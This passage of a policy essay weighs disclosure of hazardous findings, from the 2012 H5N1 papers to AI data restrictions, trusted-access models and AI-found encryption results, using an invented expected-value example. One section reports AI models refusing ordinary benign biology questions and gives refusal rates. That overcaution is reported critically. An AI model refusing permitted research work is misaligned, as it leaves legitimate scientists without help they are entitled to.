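The government accepted the advice, which was not binding on the authors or journals, and began working on a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that the team publishing in *Science* disagreed with the advice but sent in a revised version. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, accepted the board's motives but considered full details of flu research essential for public health.

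On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and in work with the viruses they had already made. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that they extended the pause by almost eight months and formally ended it a year after the announcement. The journals separately delayed publication.

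In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including some who had taken part in the research or its oversight. After reading the full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security, they agreed that redaction would not work for them. Some pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. There was also no quick way to build a system that would send the details to health laboratories around the world and keep the information secret. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and a plan for explaining the research to the public.

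These objections weaken both advantages of a partial answer. In the invented example, if readers could reconstruct enough of the withheld details to raise the partial answer's loss from 180,000 to more than 300,000 deaths, tossing a coin between giving the full answer and withholding it would be better than giving the partial one (own calculation). The partial answer's benefit would also shrink if there were no way to get the details to the laboratories that needed them.

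The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, unpublished data on how the virus was spreading, and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a disagreement about the facts. The majority thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so they saw no immediate route to misuse. They expected the mutation data to help health officials monitor the virus. The minority thought Fouchier's virus did spread this way and seemed as dangerous as the original. They doubted the data would help much soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible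 virus in time.

The majority now also worried that withholding the details could damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic. In December the members had focused mainly on the danger of publishing.

In March, the board said its standard was to support unrestricted publication unless direct misuse could pose a significant near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The first exception works like a harm limit. Anyone who wanted to restrict a paper had to show that one of these exceptions applied.

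New information was only part of the reason for the reversal. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns says officials "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and no agency would take on the job. This left only full publication or suppression. In the invented example, removing the partial answer can change the decision in either direction. An answerer using expected value would switch to the full answer if p was between 0.263 and 0.333, and to withholding if p was between 0.333 and 0.455 (own calculation).

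The US health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute delayed the papers by several months and stopped some experiments for a year, and nobody knows how many lives, if any, were lost or saved as a result.

### Learning from what followed

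There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to cause harm. But the absence of a catastrophe after a release is weak evidence that the release was safe, especially when the risk has a fat tail.

Suppose that in 2012 somebody thought it equally likely that publication created no danger and that it created a 1 per cent yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. After 14 years without such a pandemic, the probability of the second possibility would have fallen only from 50 to 46 per cent. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the second possibility would still imply 100,000 expected deaths a year. Somebody with no starting beliefs could use those 14 years to rule out only a yearly chance above about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (own calculation).

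A short record without a disaster also provides little evidence of how large one would be, because it will usually miss the extreme events in a fat-tailed distribution. Treating each quiet year as proof of safety would increase confidence until a disaster happened.

The benefits are also hard to measure. If officials used the mutation data to stop an outbreak early, nobody could know how far it would otherwise have spread. The lack of a bird flu pandemic therefore does not show that the majority was right about surveillance, just as the lack of an attack does not show that it was right about misuse.

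The dispute taught people more about procedure, because the procedural results were visible within months. They learned that redaction needs a distribution system, which takes time to set up. The board also concluded that reviewers should look for dangers early in a project, before the paper is finished. A US policy released that March required regular reviews of government-funded research on certain pathogens and toxins.

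### Restricting data before a model learns from it

Restricting a paper does not stop an AI model from working out the same thing from other data. In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues) proposed a five-tier system for restricting a narrow band of pathogen data. It focuses on data that could give a model dangerous abilities, such as predicting or designing more transmissible variants of a virus. The system classifies data by the abilities they could give a model rather than by the pathogen they describe, according to a summary of a Lawfare interview with some of those who proposed it. It draws on existing laboratory safety levels and genetic privacy rules.

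The proposal resembles a harm limit on whole categories of data. Reviewers would classify each type of data by what a model could learn from it, so they would not need to estimate the chance of an attack for every request. But they would still have to decide how dangerous a model's ability must be to justify restricting the data.

The main drawback is likely to be delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in that pandemic. In the invented example, a restriction that prevents all misuse but causes a delay that loses a tenth of the benefit is worthwhile when p is above 0.048, the same threshold as for waiting for a perfect test. If an epidemic raised the benefit from 300,000 to 800,000 lives, the restriction would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.118 (own calculation). A restriction that makes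 sense in normal times might therefore need an emergency exception.

Restricting data also requires a way to admit legitimate users, which officials did not have in 2012. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes one for AI tools, with risk levels for the tools, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify them. NTI adds that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. Access is easier to control for a tool that runs on its developer's computers than for a paper, because users receive only answers to their own questions and the developer can cut them off.

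### Safeguards for a danger that nobody can rule out

AI companies have also added safeguards before establishing that a model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards (ASL-3), including better protection against theft of the model and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model was capable enough to require these measures but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

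In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level, in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter controls. OpenAI now treats Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

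In each case the company could have carried on as before, waited for better evidence, or added safeguards. Adding safeguards follows the same precautionary rule as the first H5N1 advice. The companies acted because they could not rule out the danger, but they did not withhold the models permanently.

This can be reasonable even when the danger is fairly unlikely, if the safeguards block little of the benefit. Suppose that, in the invented example, filters prevent 90 per cent of the deaths from misuse and block 5 per cent of the benefit. The full answer has a higher expected value with filters than without when p is above 0.027 (own calculation). An answerer could therefore choose the filters without knowing whether p is 0.05 or 0.4.

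Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger. A laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, for example, could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. The more evidence a company requires before ruling out a danger, the more often it will add safeguards. Companies make this judgement about their own products and have a commercial interest in the result.

If no attacks followed, it would still be unclear whether the safeguards were necessary. The filters might have stopped attackers, the models might never have been dangerous, or nobody might have tried.

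### Choosing who gets the stronger model

In 2026 several companies began giving some users access to abilities they withheld from others. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October. Infobae reports that it has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only which questions the model will answer and who can use it.

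OpenAI requires organisations to show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, and control over who has access. Customers must have a qualified person review results before using them in experiments, publications or major decisions. The model still refuses requests for help with making biological weapons. Two services based on the same model can give different answers to the same question because OpenAI applies different rules to their users.

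Google is also withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes other approaches to models that could help with cyberattacks.

| Developer and model | Decision | Closest policy in the invented example |
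|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6 | Answers more biology questions, but only for approved organisations | Fuller answers for a few readers |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Available only to selected organisations for defensive security | Full answer for a few, withholding from the rest |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Fewer cyber abilities for everyone | Partial answer |
| Alibaba, latest Qwen | No weights to download | Answers without giving away the answerer |
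| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 | Weights released after security reviews and warnings to organisations with weaknesses | Full answer after a delay |

*Decisions reported by Infobae and by Ding and Anderson. The comparisons with the example are approximate.*

The most important difference is whether a company can reverse its decision. OpenAI can cut off an approved laboratory, but Z.AI cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Reducing a model's abilities before release lowers the danger from every user but also takes those abilities away from defenders. Selective access lets some defenders keep them, although the company may approve the wrong users or exclude people who need help.

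Restricting one model reduces the risk very little if an attacker can get equally useful help elsewhere, and it still burdens legitimate users. Ding and Anderson report that hackers used DeepSeek's open-weight model to attack organisations in 14 countries. China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking important infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ban would cover many developers at once, but not those outside China.

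Limiting access to approved users can also be dangerous, because of theft, carelessness or a bad choice of users by the company. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that trusted-access programmes are evaluated for risk less consistently than ordinary releases, even though they may substantially change a model's biological risk. A risk estimate for the public version may not apply to a version that refuses fewer requests, even if its users are more trustworthy.

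Governments are starting to support such access. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to the Hindustan Times, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind will look to provide trusted access to its models. The lab could give researchers another way to use restricted tools, but the companies helping to fund it also make many of the models that need scrutiny.

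### Legitimate questions that go unanswered

Biologists complain that safeguards block ordinary research questions. Companies often publish figures on how many dangerous requests a model refuses, but anyone deciding on safeguards also needs to know how many harmless requests it refuses.

OpenAI's results for GPT-Rosalind-6 suggest how much difference a refusal policy can make. Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. When refusals counted as wrong, Astra scored 63.3 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent. Some refusals may be appropriate because the test deliberately asks about hazardous subjects, so the refusal rates don't measure wrongful refusal.

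SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes three categories of biology topics. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict the most dangerous topics, open potentially risky research to verified scientists, and let everyone ask about the remaining biology, including harmless questions close to the boundary. BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by specialists, tests harmless questions separately.

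SecureBio tracked models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most results hardly changed, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November. These figures probably understate how often ordinary users get an answer, because the test includes questions chosen for being close to the boundary.

If filters blocked the same shares of the benefit in the invented example, they would be much harder to justify. Filters that prevent 90 per cent of deaths from misuse are worthwhile only if p is above 0.26 when they block 63 per cent of the benefit, or above 0.19 when they block 43 per cent. The threshold is 0.027 when they block only 5 per cent (own calculation). A company that adds filters in response to an uncertain danger should therefore measure wrongful refusals as carefully as the danger.

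Even a correct measurement of a model's responses can go out of date. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A biologist may lose or regain access to useful answers without any announcement. A test at launch can also miss a later change that lets more dangerous answers through.

### Mathematical discoveries and broken codes

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. The warning was about accuracy rather than misuse, so the release is poor evidence of how OpenAI weighs hazards. If a result cannot help anyone cause harm, giving the full answer is best under every rule considered here.

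Some mathematics carries a risk because modern encryption relies on problems that are hard to solve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. One paper describes a method for quantum computers that solves some of the underlying problems faster than any other known method when the keys are extremely large. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that the method is far slower than existing ones for the key sizes people use.

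Before publishing a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption, Anthropic tested whether it could become a practical threat and concluded that it could not. It also shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government. Three independent researchers told NPR that the attack was completely impractical, because the quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic then published the most important papers and proofs in full so that others could check them and use them to improve encryption standards.

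This closely resembles a policy of testing first and then giving the full answer. It caused some delay and several days of speculation about a much more serious discovery. The decision was easier than the H5N1 decision because reviewers could calculate what an attack would require without predicting how living viruses or secret weapons programmes would behave.

Two days later, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not publish them. It was unclear whether the discoveries included Anthropic's lattice result. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

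OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies urged organisations everywhere to make the same move. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something important but could not yet give all the details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. In effect, the agencies and companies revealed that there was a problem and how to reduce the danger, but not how to carry out an attack.

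The warning also created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because attackers learned from it that there was something worth finding. The official messages were also hard to interpret. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries, alongside advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", while the NSA and two other bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, but organisations had little information for deciding how much to spend and how quickly to act.

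Delay helps in this case even if nobody learns more about the danger, because people can replace vulnerable systems while the details remain secret. If replacements halved the loss from misuse in the invented example, releasing the full answer would be better than withholding it for p up to 0.5, instead of 0.333 (own calculation). The H5N1 reviewers had no comparable way to remove the vulnerability, although vaccines and surveillance could have reduced the harm.

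Secrecy cannot protect encrypted messages that adversaries have already copied and plan to read later. It may also fail before organisations finish replacing vulnerable cryptography. A US order from June 2026 gives government organisations until 2030 to protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems, and until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures. If a secret method had a 10 per cent chance of leaking or being rediscovered each year, it would have a 34 per cent chance of getting out within four years (own calculation).
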